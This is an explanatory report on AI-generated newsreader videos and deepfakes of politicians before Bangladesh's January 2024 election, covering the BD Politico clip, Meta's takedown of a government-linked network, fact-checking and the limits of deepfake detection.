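# AI news presenters and deepfakes before Bangladesh's January 2024 election

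## What was at stake in the election, and what is an AI news presenter?

Bangladesh, a South Asian country of some 170 million people, held a general election on 7 January 2024. In the months before it, pro-government news outlets and influencers spread political disinformation made with cheap commercial AI tools. *Deepfakes for $24 a month* (Parkin, 2023), a Financial Times report published a few weeks before the vote, described several examples. In the main one, a video from the online outlet BD Politico, an AI-generated newsreader accused US diplomats of interfering in the election. Other videos showed opposition politicians saying things they had never said.

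### The election and the quarrel with Washington

The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, led the Awami League, which had governed since 2009. Her main opponent was the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), the party of former prime minister Khaleda Zia, whose son Tarique Rahman ran it from exile in London. The BNP had boycotted the 2014 election, and the 2018 election was also disputed. For the 2024 election, the party wanted Hasina to step down and let a caretaker government oversee the vote. She refused, as American University's *Understanding Bangladesh's Election Results* (2024) recounts, and the BNP boycotted the election again.

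By then much of its leadership was in jail. The party's large rally in Dhaka, the capital, on 28 October 2023 ended in clashes with the police. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2023), published four weeks later, reported almost 10,000 arrests of opposition activists since the rally and at least 16 deaths, including two police officers. The police had arrested the BNP's secretary general, Mirza Fakhrul Islam Alamgir, and the authorities had sealed the party's offices as a crime scene. Human Rights Watch found violence on all sides, but it also had footage of Awami League supporters with wooden batons marching alongside police. One police report accused a BNP activist of throwing Molotov cocktails at the rally, although he had died three years earlier. When reporters asked about prison crowding, the home minister replied that the prisons could keep 90,000 inmates in space meant for 42,000.

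The United States publicly pressed the government for a fair vote and had penalties to back this up. On 10 December 2021 it had imposed sanctions on the Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police force, after widespread allegations of grave human rights abuses. On 24 May 2023 it announced that it would restrict visas for any Bangladeshi it believed to be undermining the election. Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Secretary Blinken on Bangladesh Human Rights* lists current and former officials, party members and police among those covered by the policy. On 22 September 2023 the State Department said it had begun to apply the restrictions. Ali Riaz, a political scientist, took this as a sign that the US was ready to act, but in Illinois State University's *Riaz interviewed by The Daily Star* (2023) he also warned that a visa policy alone would not produce a fair election.

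Hasina treated the pressure as an attempt to remove her. She told parliament in April 2023 that the US "can overthrow the government in any country, particularly Muslim countries". The Diplomat's *The Bad Blood Between Sheikh Hasina and the US* (2024) places the remark in a long series of similar accusations. In early November 2023, according to Human Rights Watch, leaders of her party, the Awami League, repeatedly threatened to beat or kill the US ambassador, Peter Haas. Hasina and the party's general secretary told members to stop, and a court dismissed a case against some of those who had made the threats.

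Anti-American disinformation was well under way before AI newsreaders were used to spread it. The Diplomat's *Deep Fakes and Disinformation in Bangladesh* dates its start to soon after the 2021 sanctions. The best evidence came from fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, who in September 2023 examined more than 700 opinion articles by 35 supposed experts with false names and false posts at well-known universities. The articles praised the Bangladeshi government, and fierce criticism of Washington was a core theme. Some appeared on the government's own websites.

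The same article in The Diplomat offers two explanations for why a government that was certain to win would bother with disinformation. The first, from anonymous sources, is that disinformation had become a business involving government agencies, friendly journalists and young tech entrepreneurs. That may well be true, though outsiders can't check it. The second is geopolitics, which better explains the choice of target. With the BNP off the ballot, the open questions were how many people would vote and whether foreign governments would accept the result. Among the foreign critics, the US had the most obvious means to make trouble over the result.

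The Awami League won by a wide margin, as expected. International IDEA's *Bangladesh* (2024) gives the party 223 of 300 seats and independents, most of them its allies, another 62. Turnout was about 41 per cent, down from 80 per cent in 2018. VOA's *U.S. Voices Concern Over Bangladesh's Parliamentary Elections* quotes a statement by State Department spokesman Matthew Miller that the elections "were not free or fair". ABC17 News' *The US and UK say Bangladesh's elections extending Hasina's rule were not credible* reports that Hasina insisted they were free and fair, and that China, Russia and India congratulated her.

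Sheikh Hasina stayed in power for seven months after the election, until a student-led uprising ended her rule. She fled to India by helicopter on 5 August 2024 (Chabba, 2026, *Exiled PM Sheikh Hasina vows return to Bangladesh*). On 12 May 2025 the home ministry suspended the Awami League's activities until the party's trials at a Bangladeshi war-crimes tribunal end. The suspension was still in force in late November 2026, when bdnews24.com published *July activists want Awami League outlawed as 'terrorist group'* (2026). The BNP won 209 of 300 seats in the election on 12 February 2026 (Das, 2026, *From election to Iran war*), and Tarique Rahman became prime minister five days later.

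### How a customer makes a newsreader

The newsreader in the BD Politico video was a stock avatar, a digital presenter generated from footage of a real actor that a vendor's customers can make speak any script. Several companies sell access to such avatars by subscription. HeyGen, based in Los Angeles, supplied this one. Synthesia, an older rival based in London, features in most of the earlier cases. Customers ordinarily use avatars for staff training, product adverts and health information, and the process is the same for a political script.

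A customer in 2023 began by picking a face from a gallery. The vendor had already done the difficult part, filming an actor and building a model of how that person looks while talking. Synthesia offered 93 avatars in March 2023, each with a first name, according to AFP's report in Buenos Aires Times, *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023). The HeyGen avatar in the BD Politico video was called "Edward".

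Next the customer typed or pasted in a script and chose a voice, which set the language and accent. After that, the customer only had to press a button. A speech synthesiser turned the text into a soundtrack, and a video model then generated the avatar's face frame by frame so that the lips matched the sounds. The actor never spoke the words and did not need to know about them.

Making a video with an AI presenter takes little skill or time. Washington State University's *Handout for HeyGen AI* (2024), a guide to using HeyGen inside the design website Canva, has nine steps. The first five only get the user to the right menu, and the other four are to choose an avatar, add a background and a script, choose a voice, and click "Generate Video". Synthesia's customers could have a finished video within 10 minutes, according to *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023),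 a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times.

At this point the customer has a video of a person talking to the camera. To make it look like a news bulletin, the customer adds a studio background, a channel logo, a caption strip along the bottom of the screen, and cutaway footage that plays while the presenter keeps talking. HeyGen now sells all of this together, and in *Make a News Video with AI* it invites customers to choose an "AI News Anchor" and add captions, stock footage and branding. In 2023 a customer could just as well add these elements in any ordinary video editor. BD Politico's video cut between its presenter and images of rioting, a technique as old as television news.

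HeyGen subscriptions start at $24 a month, according to Parkin, so a single clip can cost less than that. A staffed studio segment needs a presenter, a camera and operator, lights, a microphone, a set or green screen, and an editor, and most of these are needed again if the script changes after recording. UNC Charlotte's *AI Helpful Tips* (2026), which recommends HeyGen to the university's staff, makes a milder version of the same case, that ordinary video takes time, equipment and editing, whereas an avatar works from a typed script.

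Avatars save propagandists money, but their main advantage may be that they replace a human presenter, who could refuse the script, ask who is paying, or talk to a journalist afterwards. Before avatars existed, people who wanted a fake newsreader had to accept that risk. An influence operation in Pakistan, which the network-analysis company Graphika exposed in 2021, hired commercial script readers to narrate its false news reports.

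Someone using an AI news presenter still has to write a script that sounds like news and find an audience for it. Several people who tried this before 2024 failed at one or the other.

### Avatars, deepfakes and cheapfakes

In the stricter sense, a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The fakes of BNP politicians that circulated before the election fit this definition. *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity* (Ranka, Surana and colleagues, 2024) traces the word to a Reddit user of that name who posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses in 2017. The press often uses the word more loosely, which blurs a useful distinction. Parkin's headline applies it to all of the Bangladeshi videos, and The Diplomat applies it to the newsreader.

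A deepfake of a politician works only if viewers recognise the politician, and that politician can publicly deny it. A stock avatar such as "Edward" impersonates nobody the viewer knows, so its maker has no reputation to exploit, and viewers have no past statements to compare with the new ones. The maker relies instead on the look and sound of a newsroom, with its desk, captions and level tone of voice, and on most people's habit of listening to someone in that setting. There is no victim to deny the video, so a fact-checker has to check the claims in the script one by one.

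An avatar is technically a deepfake, since it shows a real actor's face speaking words the actor never said. But the audience does not know the actor, and the deception does not depend on who the actor is. Viewers who are deceived wrongly believe there is a newsroom.

The format also suits the technology because a newsreader sits still in even light and looks straight ahead, so the software doesn't have to generate the movements it handles worst. The German broadcaster DW ranks fake newscasts among the most polished AI-generated content and attributes this partly to the static studio. But a stock face is much easier to trace than a custom-made one, because the vendor shows it in advertising and other customers use it too.

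Posing as a news organisation does not require AI, though an AI avatar adds a presenter's face and voice. In December 2018, just before the previous election, Facebook removed nine pages and six accounts in Bangladesh that imitated credible news outlets and posted material against the opposition. According to The Diplomat, Facebook's investigators linked them to people associated with the government.

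Most political fakery in Bangladesh was cruder than this. A cheapfake is misleading media made without generative AI, by ordinary editing such as cutting, splicing or recaptioning. Das gives typical examples from early 2026, when people shared old footage of demonstrations as if it showed new Awami League rallies. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs the Bangladeshi media research firm Digitally Right, told Parkin that conventional photo and video editing still accounted for most of the disinformation in late 2023, and that the use of AI was "still at an experimentation level". A single video can also fall into more than one category. An avatar newscast, for example, can cut away to miscaptioned footage.

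### Earlier synthetic newsreaders

AI news presenters had appeared in political propaganda before Bangladesh's election. In late 2022 Graphika found two videos from "Wolf News", an outlet that probably never existed, in a pro-Chinese spam network it had followed for years. One attacked the US government over gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of US-China cooperation to the world economy. The analysts at first took the two presenters for paid actors. Then a reverse image search turned up the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one for a freight broker in which the man introduces himself as "Mr. Cruise" and says he is an avatar. Both were in Synthesia's catalogue, where subscriptions started at $30 a month. *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, Graphika's report, describes this as the first state-aligned operation in which Graphika had seen AI-generated footage of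 fictitious people. The English was full of mistakes, and none of the videos got more than 300 views.

Venezuela's version reached far more people. In early 2023 a YouTube channel called House of News, also using Synthesia avatars, ran English-language reports claiming that Venezuelan poverty was exaggerated and that beach tourism was booming. The videos drew hundreds of thousands of views, and state television broadcast some of them. María Virginia Marín, who heads the Venezuelan monitoring group ProBox, thought they could persuade because viewers saw "a so-called reporter speaking in English in what looks like international media". President Nicolás Maduro, when accused of being behind them, said it was "popular intelligence" and did an impression of a robot. Wolf News used avatars from the same company, so the software is unlikely to explain the difference in reach. State television and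 a network of friendly accounts spread House of News's videos, while Wolf News relied on fake accounts with few followers.

In March 2023 YouTube suspended House of News and four other accounts that had shared pro-government misinformation. Synthesia banned the customer and then prohibited all news-style videos. That rule applied only to Synthesia's customers, and BD Politico used a HeyGen avatar for the newsreader it posted six months later.

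## What did the Financial Times find, and who was behind BD Politico?

BD Politico posted its newsreader video on X in September 2023, presenting it as a bulletin from a channel called "World News". In a studio segment intercut with images of rioting, the newsreader accused US diplomats of interfering in the election and blamed them for political violence. Parkin found the same newsreader in HeyGen's promotional material, where he is a stock avatar named "Edward".

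The channel's name, "World News", hid the video's origin. Viewers who took it for a foreign broadcaster would have thought an outsider was criticising Washington, but the video came from a Bangladeshi outlet that supported the government. House of News had used a similar deception for Venezuela earlier that year.

Parkin gives the month of the post but not the day, so the clip may have appeared before or after the State Department began applying its visa restrictions on 22 September. Either way, it appeared before the BNP's rally of 28 October, so the rioting it shows can't be from that day. Parkin doesn't identify the footage. If it showed an unrelated event, the clip was also partly a cheapfake.

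Parkin documents only one HeyGen video, which targeted the United States. He names only one of the pro-government outlets behind the disinformation, BD Politico. His two examples of attacks on the BNP are deepfakes of its politicians. One was made with software from D-ID, a company in Tel Aviv, and he names no vendor for the other.

Nobody seems to have published a view count for the "Edward" clip, so its audience could have been small or large, and nobody seems to have found a second avatar newscast from BD Politico. Dhaka Tribune's *Bangladesh grapples with deepfakes ahead of polls* (2023) summarised the story for Bangladeshi readers on 15 December, but it adds no figures or further clips. The video is good evidence that someone on the government's side had tried an AI newsreader, but it doesn't show whether the newsreader changed anyone's mind.

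### How strong is the link to HeyGen?

Parkin states as fact that BD Politico's video came from HeyGen, but the published evidence is the presenter's face. Neither company answered the newspaper's questions, so nobody with access to the customer's account has confirmed it. The evidence for the D-ID video is better in this respect, because D-ID told Parkin that it was moving to block the user.

The match is still strong, and Graphika used the same kind of match to link Wolf News to Synthesia. In a tutorial on its stock avatars, which it calls "public avatars", HeyGen introduces "Edward" alongside Blake, Austin and Leah.

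There is no evidence that BD Politico hired the actor behind "Edward" to read the script, or that someone copied HeyGen's promotional footage and altered the lips with different software. Either method could have put that face in a video, but it would have been much more trouble than a $24 subscription.

The avatar's face can't identify the customer who made the video. According to HeyGen, the actors behind its public avatars agreed to their use, and any subscriber in any country could have typed the script. HeyGen's account and payment records would presumably narrow this down, but the company has not made them public. Some AI companies do publish what they learn about such customers. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, described an automated network that had used Claude to produce fake Bengali news in favour of the Awami League, according to Manab Zamin's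 *আওয়ামী লীগের পক্ষে ভুয়া খবর ছড়ানোর নেটওয়ার্ক শনাক্ত, ২৯ অ্যাকাউন্ট বন্ধ* (2026). That network has no known connection to BD Politico.

### Meta's takedown in May 2024

When Parkin's article appeared, the public knew BD Politico only as a pro-government online outlet. The first substantial evidence about who ran it came from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on 29 May 2024, almost five months after the vote. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2024* (2024) announced six newly disrupted covert operations, including one in Bangladesh. A longer document by the company's security staff gives the details.

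*Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 Pages for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. The network operated from Bangladesh and addressed Bangladeshis, mostly in Bengali and sometimes in English. It praised the government and accused the BNP of corruption and of causing violence before the election. Its operators tried to hide their identities, but Meta "found links to individuals associated with the Awami League party" and with the Centre for Research and Information (CRI).

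Meta describes CRI only as a non-profit in Bangladesh, but UNB's *CRI coordinator* calls it the Awami League's research wing. UNB is a Bangladeshi news agency, and the item is a friendly one about a fellowship for one of CRI's staff.

BD Politico's name appears in the appendix, where Meta lists the web domains, accounts and other traces ("threat indicators") that it considers part of an operation it has removed. Four of the Bangladeshi entries carry the name: two web domains, an X account and a YouTube channel. Meta listed them under assets the network had acquired. This is a much stronger claim than saying the network had shared BD Politico's posts, and Meta warns in the appendix that sharing an operation's links is not enough to tie an account to it.

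The network behind BD Politico used many other brands. The appendix lists 16 domains and names six invented news outlets: Dhaka Television, London Bangla News, BNP Para, Bangla Politix, Bangladesh Perspectives and BDAnalytica. Some of the network's Pages used the names of real Bangladeshi news organisations. A few had the BNP's name in their titles but posted material against the party, so readers could have mistaken the attacks for internal dissent.

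Many of these brands had a website and accounts on several platforms as well as a Facebook Page, a tactic Meta calls backstopping. A suspicious reader who searches for an outlet's name finds a site and a video channel, and may conclude that the outlet is genuine. BD Politico fits the pattern, with its domains, X account and YouTube channel. The network had also registered its domains under privacy protection, which keeps the owner's name out of the public register.

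The network's posting hours also suggest a job rather than a hobby, though they don't show who the employer was. It posted between 07:00 and 21:00 GMT, with a peak from 13:00 to 18:00, and notably less on Fridays. Bangladesh is six hours ahead, so posting ran from early afternoon to three in the morning there and peaked between seven in the evening and midnight. Franklin and colleagues call this a regular shift pattern. The evening peak alone would prove little, since volunteers also post after work and many readers are online then. The drop on Fridays is stronger evidence, because Friday is the weekly day of rest in Bangladesh, when volunteers would have had more time to post.

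### How large was the network?

Meta said about 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the network's Pages, and The Daily Star's *Meta removes 50 FB accounts, 98 pages linked to AL, CRI* gives the same number. Prothom Alo's *Misleading information on Facebook, ‘affiliation’ with ruling party* gives "more than 34 million", which is ten times too high and presumably the result of a misplaced decimal point. A Prothom Alo news story, *Facebook removes accounts linked to Awami League*, says some individual Pages had millions of followers, but Meta published only the total for all 98.

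Even the correct number is unusually large for such an operation. The Pages in the other five networks that Meta removed, from China, Croatia, Iran, Israel and an unknown country, had about 24,000 followers combined. Meta said it had caught many of the campaigns in its report before they could build an audience, but the Bangladeshi campaign clearly wasn't one of them.

Before Bangladesh's 2018 election, Facebook removed a group of fake news Pages, including one named "BBC Bangla". Gleicher (2018), in *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Bangladesh*, reported that the group had about 11,900 followers and had spent around $800 on advertising. The later network had almost 300 times as many followers but had spent about $60 on adverts, so its operators had evidently found ways to gain followers without paying Facebook for them. Meta doesn't say how many of those followers were real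 people.

None of this measures the audience of the "Edward" clip. BD Politico posted the clip on X, whereas the 3.4 million accounts followed Facebook Pages. Meta gives no separate figure for BD Politico on any platform.

### Did the Awami League run it?

BD Politico posted the clip on X. Meta later listed BD Politico's X account as part of a covert network, which it linked to individuals associated with the Awami League and CRI. It is reasonable to infer that people close to the party were involved in the outlet that published the clip. However, this inference depends mostly on Meta's word, because Meta did not publish the evidence for its links.

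Meta's wording is also narrower than some of the headlines. Meta refers to individuals "associated with" the party, who could be senior officials, junior employees or contractors. It doesn't say that the party ordered the work, paid for it or knew of it. It also doesn't say which individuals worked on which brands, so the people it identified may have run Dhaka Television, for example, and had little to do with BD Politico.

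One of Meta's indicators points to a particular person. The list contains only two X accounts, BD Politico's and one with the handle "tonmoybuet", whose holder Prothom Alo identified as Tonmoy Ahmed, coordinator of the Awami League's web team. Ahmed was also a coordinator at CRI and the subject of UNB's item about the fellowship. This makes the connection with the party more concrete than Meta's general statement does. Global Voices (2024), in *Bangladesh: Meta accuses ruling party and think tank of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, slightly overstated the finding by writing that Meta had identified Ahmed as associated with the network. Meta's document lists the account but doesn't name its owner. Nor does Meta say that Ahmed ran BD Politico or had anything to do with the newsreader video. Ahmed rejected Meta's findings as biased and politically motivated.

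Meta doesn't mention the HeyGen clip either. Its report discusses AI-generated newsreaders, but the examples are the pro-Chinese network behind Wolf News and propaganda broadcasts for the Islamic State group. Meta says it found this separate network while looking into some spam-like accounts in the region that it had removed in 2023 and that were artificially boosting posts. The Financial Times started from the fake presenter, so it and Meta seem to have arrived at BD Politico independently. Their agreement makes it more likely that the outlet was not an ordinary news site, but it doesn't show who wrote the script or opened the HeyGen account.

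### The Awami League's reply

The party's office secretary, Biplob Barua, called the report politically biased and wanted to know the political identity of whoever had supplied Facebook's information, as quoted in Dhaka Tribune's *Facebook removes coordinated fake accounts linked to Awami League* (2024). Barua and Ahmed complained that Meta had done nothing about disinformation against the party, and Ahmed pointed to hundreds of Facebook links attacking Hasina, her family and other party leaders. This complaint is irrelevant to who controlled the accounts Meta took down, though it may have been a fair criticism of Facebook. None of the replies quoted in the press mentions BD Politico by name.

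Mohammad Ali Arafat, the state minister for information and broadcasting, made the more serious objection. He told Prothom Alo that Meta had not explained how the people behind the accounts were involved with the Awami League or CRI, and that it had offered "no specific evidence". He was right that the public can't check this. Meta published the domains and account names but not the records linking them to people, so outsiders have to decide how far they trust Meta. Companies do have some reason to hold such material back. In the pages on a Russian operation, Meta says that too much detail would teach operators how to avoid detection.

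Arafat's other arguments are weaker. He said that Awami League supporters naturally talk about BNP corruption and that Meta had not shown which posts were untrue. But Meta didn't remove the accounts for false statements. Its rule is about fake accounts and concealed coordination, so a network can break it even if everything it posts is accurate.

Arafat also suggested that activists from the BNP and Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party, were behind the report. Meta says the case grew out of its own earlier work on spam. It credits outsiders when they help. The same report acknowledges a Croatian campaign group for the Croatian case and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, for the Israeli one, and in 2018 Gleicher acknowledged a tip from Graphika about Bangladesh. The report credits no outsiders for this case, which counts a little against Arafat's theory, though an anonymous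 tip would not appear in a public report. Sumon Rahman, a professor of media studies at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh, told Prothom Alo that he saw no political motive on Meta's part.

By 3 June Arafat had moved from criticism to threats. In Dhaka Tribune's *Arafat* (2024) he said the authorities would write to Meta for an explanation, and Facebook would face consequences if it didn't investigate impartially. If Meta sided with the government's enemies, he added, "we will shut them down if needed".

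## Which politicians and candidates were faked, and did it affect the vote?

BD Politico's newsreader attacked American diplomats, but most of the other known fakes targeted Bangladeshis. By polling day, fact-checkers had identified deepfakes of four BNP politicians, two independent candidates and a senior police officer. No published evidence links any of these deepfakes to BD Politico.

### The BNP's politicians

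The best-documented case is a video of Rashed Iqbal Khan that spread on 8 August 2023, the day the BNP made him president of its student wing. In it, he appeared to say that he was "only 47 years old" and had a 27-year-old son and an eight-year-old granddaughter, and to ask students to call him uncle or grandfather.

The fact-checking outlet Newschecker exposed the video as fake in *Fact check* (2023). A reverse image search led to a photo on Khan's own Facebook account, and the video had a "D-ID" watermark. Two days after the video appeared, Khan held up his national identity card in an interview. The card gave his date of birth as 1 December 1987, so he was 35. Dismislab, another fact-checking organisation, reached the same verdict in Toma's *Deepfake videos of politicians spreading on Facebook*, which dates the photo to 21 February.

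D-ID's software turns a photo and a script into a video in which the face moves to match the words. This explains most of the flaws that Newschecker noticed. The voice was robotic and had no echo, although no microphone was visible near Khan, and only his face moved.

The Tech Global Institute, a think-tank, told Parkin that the video was an effort to discredit Khan. It may also have been a joke at his expense, since the script is absurd and the maker left the watermark in. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) call a fake a "deep roast" when it mocks a politician and openly uses AI, and reserve "deepfake" for attacks that hide the use of AI. Khan's video is hard to classify because people shared it as evidence of his real age.

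The fake of Tarique Rahman was much more dangerous to the BNP. It spread on Facebook in early December 2023 and showed him suggesting that the party "keep quiet" about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. Parkin calls this a potentially ruinous position in a Muslim-majority country with strong sympathy for the Palestinians. The fake also fit Hasina's claim that Washington wanted to replace her, since it showed her main opponent deferring to the Americans.

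The Tech Global Institute and Witness, a non-profit that helps people use technology to defend human rights, both concluded that the Rahman video was likely AI-generated. Parkin doesn't explain how they reached this verdict. Their verdict is more cautious than the one on Khan's video, for which the fact-checkers had both a watermark and the original photo. BOOM (2024), an Indian fact-checking outlet with a team in Bangladesh, reports that the Bangladeshi fact-checkers at FactWatch also judged the Rahman video a deepfake.

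Women in the party faced sexualised fakes. In January 2024 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn named Rumin Farhana and Nipun Roy Chowdhury as targets and reported that the videos were still circulating, although fact-checkers had debunked them quickly. Toma traced one video of Roy, from July 2023, to a web series in which someone had replaced an actress's face with hers. Debunking such videos does less good because they can humiliate the target even when viewers know they are fake. Coordinated networks also spread gendered abuse and disinformation on Facebook before the election, according to a Tech Global Institute study described in The Daily Star.

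Some deepfakes helped the government, but BOOM also debunked one in which Harun-or-Rashid, head of the Dhaka police's detective branch, appeared to criticise Hasina and ask people to boycott the election.

### Two false withdrawals

The last two deepfakes targeted women running as independents, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in the constituency of Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2. The BNP was boycotting the election, and the Awami League had fielded nobody in either seat. The women's main rivals came from the Jatiya Party, a smaller party that had an agreement with the Awami League.

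In each video the candidate appeared to say that she was withdrawing and ask her supporters to vote for someone else. The text posted with Nigar's video, written as if by her, said that she was respecting the prime minister's decision and told people to choose the plough, the ballot symbol of the Jatiya Party's Shamim Haider Patwari. The story was plausible because Hasina's party really had withdrawn its own nominee to make way for him.

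Raso examined Nigar's video for Dismislab in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*. The lips didn't match the words, the voice was nothing like hers, and the picture came from her Facebook profile. Nigar's own pages posted warnings and photos of her visiting polling centres. Raso dates the video to polling day, but BOOM dates both fakes to the day before. Both could be right, since a video posted late on Saturday would still have been spreading when voting began on Sunday.

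Aman, Dismislab's research lead, compared the Nigar and Begum videos in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*. Each combined a still image of the candidate with a computer-generated voice, and the wording was remarkably similar. A Facebook page called Gaibandha Gazette spread Nigar's video, and another called Bornil Bogura spread Begum's. Both pages had started on the same day.

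The pages probably had the same owner, or owners who were working together, since two unconnected people would be unlikely to do this. The Jatiya Party's candidates stood to gain in both seats, but that isn't evidence that they or their party made the videos, and Dismislab doesn't say who did.

People also spread false withdrawal announcements without AI. In Naogaon-5 someone set up a fake account for an independent candidate and used it to announce that he was withdrawing in favour of the Awami League. In Chattogram-8 the false announcement was a "photocard", a picture with a headline in the house style of a news outlet, in this case DBC News. A third candidate, in another Bogura seat, told police that someone had hacked his Facebook account and posted the announcement there.

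### Why detection was hard

Diya, the former Meta executive who founded the Tech Global Institute, told Parkin that reliable detection tools were lacking and that off-the-shelf products were particularly poor with languages other than English. These tools are AI models that learn to distinguish genuine from synthetic media by training on examples of both, then give each new file a score. If the examples include little Bengali speech and few South Asian faces, the score for a Bangladeshi video is much less reliable.

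In WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024), Sam Gregory of Witness says most tools have a confidence rate of 85 to 90 per cent, which drops steeply for material from places such as Bangladesh. Developers had prioritised American-accented English and faces common in the West. Many early detectors were also trained on high-quality footage, so background noise or social media compression can be enough to cause a wrong result. The free tools that most journalists can afford are the worst affected.

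When deepfakes are rare, even a detector that is 90 per cent accurate can flag more real videos than fake ones. If a newsroom used one to check 157 suspicious videos, only three of which were deepfakes, the detector would probably catch all three but also flag about 15 of the others. Diya warned WIRED that false alarms like these could inflate the statistics and encourage lawmakers to crack down on imaginary problems.

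Bangladesh's fact-checkers seem to have got most of their evidence by finding source photos, reading watermarks, comparing voices and checking what the supposed speaker was doing that day. These methods worked partly because the fakes were crude. Someone who removed the watermark and used an unpublished photo would have left much less evidence.

Speed was also a problem. Diya told WIRED that reaching a confident verdict takes at least a few weeks, by which time the damage is done. Raso could move faster because Nigar could deny the story herself, but her voters still had only hours to hear the denial.

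### The liar's dividend

Diya was more worried that politicians could dismiss genuine recordings as AI-made once people know that deepfakes exist. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend. She gave the example of an Indian politician who allegedly discussed corruption in his party in a leaked recording. He called the recording fake, but fact-checkers rejected his claim.

Her argument is somewhat convincing. Denying a recording takes almost no effort and can be done with any recording, while someone has to make each deepfake, spread it and get people to believe it. Weak detectors make denial easier, because nobody can quickly prove that a Bengali recording is genuine, and a detector that wrongly flagged it as fake would support the liar. In Bangladesh, the real footage that people had most reason to discredit showed political violence, such as Human Rights Watch's video of Awami League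 supporters marching with batons.

However, Diya was making a prediction, and her example was Indian. She didn't cite a Bangladeshi politician who had escaped a true accusation in this way. By the 2026 campaign, people were at least commenting publicly on the general distrust she feared. *Digital manipulation*, an opinion article in Prothom Alo, summed up the new attitude as "seeing means suspecting". Warnings about deepfakes may themselves add to this distrust. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that alarm about AI in elections could reduce trust in democracy.

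### Did the fakes change any votes?

Nigar won with 66,149 votes to Patwari's 43,491, according to the Daily Observer's *AL wins 3 seats, Ind 2 in Gaibandha* (2024). Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, and BOOM concedes that it may be impossible to know how much the video affected the result.

The video could have changed the result. It asked Begum's supporters to back her rival, so each one who did would have taken a vote from her and given him one. Fewer than 1,500 such voters could have decided a race that close. But nobody has shown that even 100 people changed their vote, or published a count of how many saw the video before voting. Neither Begum's defeat nor Nigar's victory shows whether the fakes affected the vote.

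The other evidence of influence is weak. Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* reports that Nigar's video "confused many voters" but gives no number. Aman and Raso point to comments such as "Good initiative taken" as a sign that viewers believed it. Some commenters probably did, but others may have been Patwari's supporters, who had reason to welcome the news, and the comments don't show whether the commenters lived in the constituency.

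The deepfakes could hardly have changed who governed the country, because the BNP's boycott had already settled that. They might have affected turnout or the BNP's reputation, but no one seems to have measured either.

Deepfakes were also a small part of the disinformation that fact-checkers handled. Rahman and Dip (2024) collected reports from four fact-checking organisations between 15 November 2023 and polling day and found 157 separate false items, of which three, or 1.9 per cent, were deepfakes. Altered videos and images made up 43.9 per cent of the techniques, clickbait thumbnails 24.5 per cent and material taken out of context 18 per cent. This supports Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury's view that ordinary editing still dominated.

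More than 43 per cent of the items in the sample targeted government institutions and another 24 per cent targeted the Awami League, compared with almost 22 per cent for opposition parties. So although the government's supporters were early users of AI, its opponents were spreading plenty of falsehoods by older means. The sample starts too late to include Khan's video, and it leaves out some fake audio of supposed phone calls that hadn't spread widely enough for fact-checkers to examine.

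Two other publications give figures so close to Rahman and Dip's count that they presumably come from it and are not independent evidence. Diya (2024), in *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms*, reports that cheapfakes made up nearly half of the election's misinformation and deepfakes under 2 per cent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reports that cheapfakes were over 20 times more common than deepfakes in Bangladesh.

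Sumon Rahman, who led that study, thinks the boycott explains why there were so few. He told BOOM that investment in deepfakes stayed small because the contest lost momentum without the opposition. This seems right for attacks on the BNP, which wasn't on the ballot and so had no votes to lose. His explanation also fits the withdrawal videos, which appeared in two of the seats where independents gave voters a real choice.

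### Research on election deepfakes elsewhere

The Knight Institute essay, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reviews 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world, collected by WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and estimated that similar content for each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They argue that falsehoods were already cheap to make but are still difficult to get to an audience. People mostly accept false claims that fit what they already believe, so a crude edit is enough to persuade them.

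Bangladesh's other false withdrawal announcements support the point about cost, but they fit the point about belief less well. Such a lie is meant to give a candidate's own supporters false news that appears to come from her, not to change anyone's opinion of her. Loyal voters may be the most likely to act on it. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that their analysis may apply best to close races between parties with similar means of reaching voters, which doesn't describe Bangladesh in 2024. They classified cases and estimated costs, but didn't measure how the fakes affected voters.

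In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a researcher named Schiff argues that deepfakes in the 2024 American campaign seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and making false impressions of candidates stick. Such damage would not show up in a single constituency's result. The Rahman video could have worked the same way, by confirming what the BNP's opponents already thought of him.

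Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. They too heard of fewer deceptive deepfakes than people had expected. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because they feared lawsuits and losing reputations they had spent years building. Those fears do little to restrain anonymous users who can simply abandon an account, and Gaibandha Gazette and Bornil Bogura look like pages run by such users.

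### AI content before the 2026 election

Two years later, AI-made political videos were common. For *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters* (Bubun and Ayon, 2026), The Daily Star's reporters monitored 615 Facebook pages, profiles and groups from 14 December 2025 to 14 January 2026. They found 97 AI-made posts on 19 of them. Supporters of Jamaat-e-Islami, by then the BNP's main rival, posted 50, supporters of the BNP 30 and supporters of the banned Awami League 17. The number of posts rose from nine in the first week to 33 in the last.

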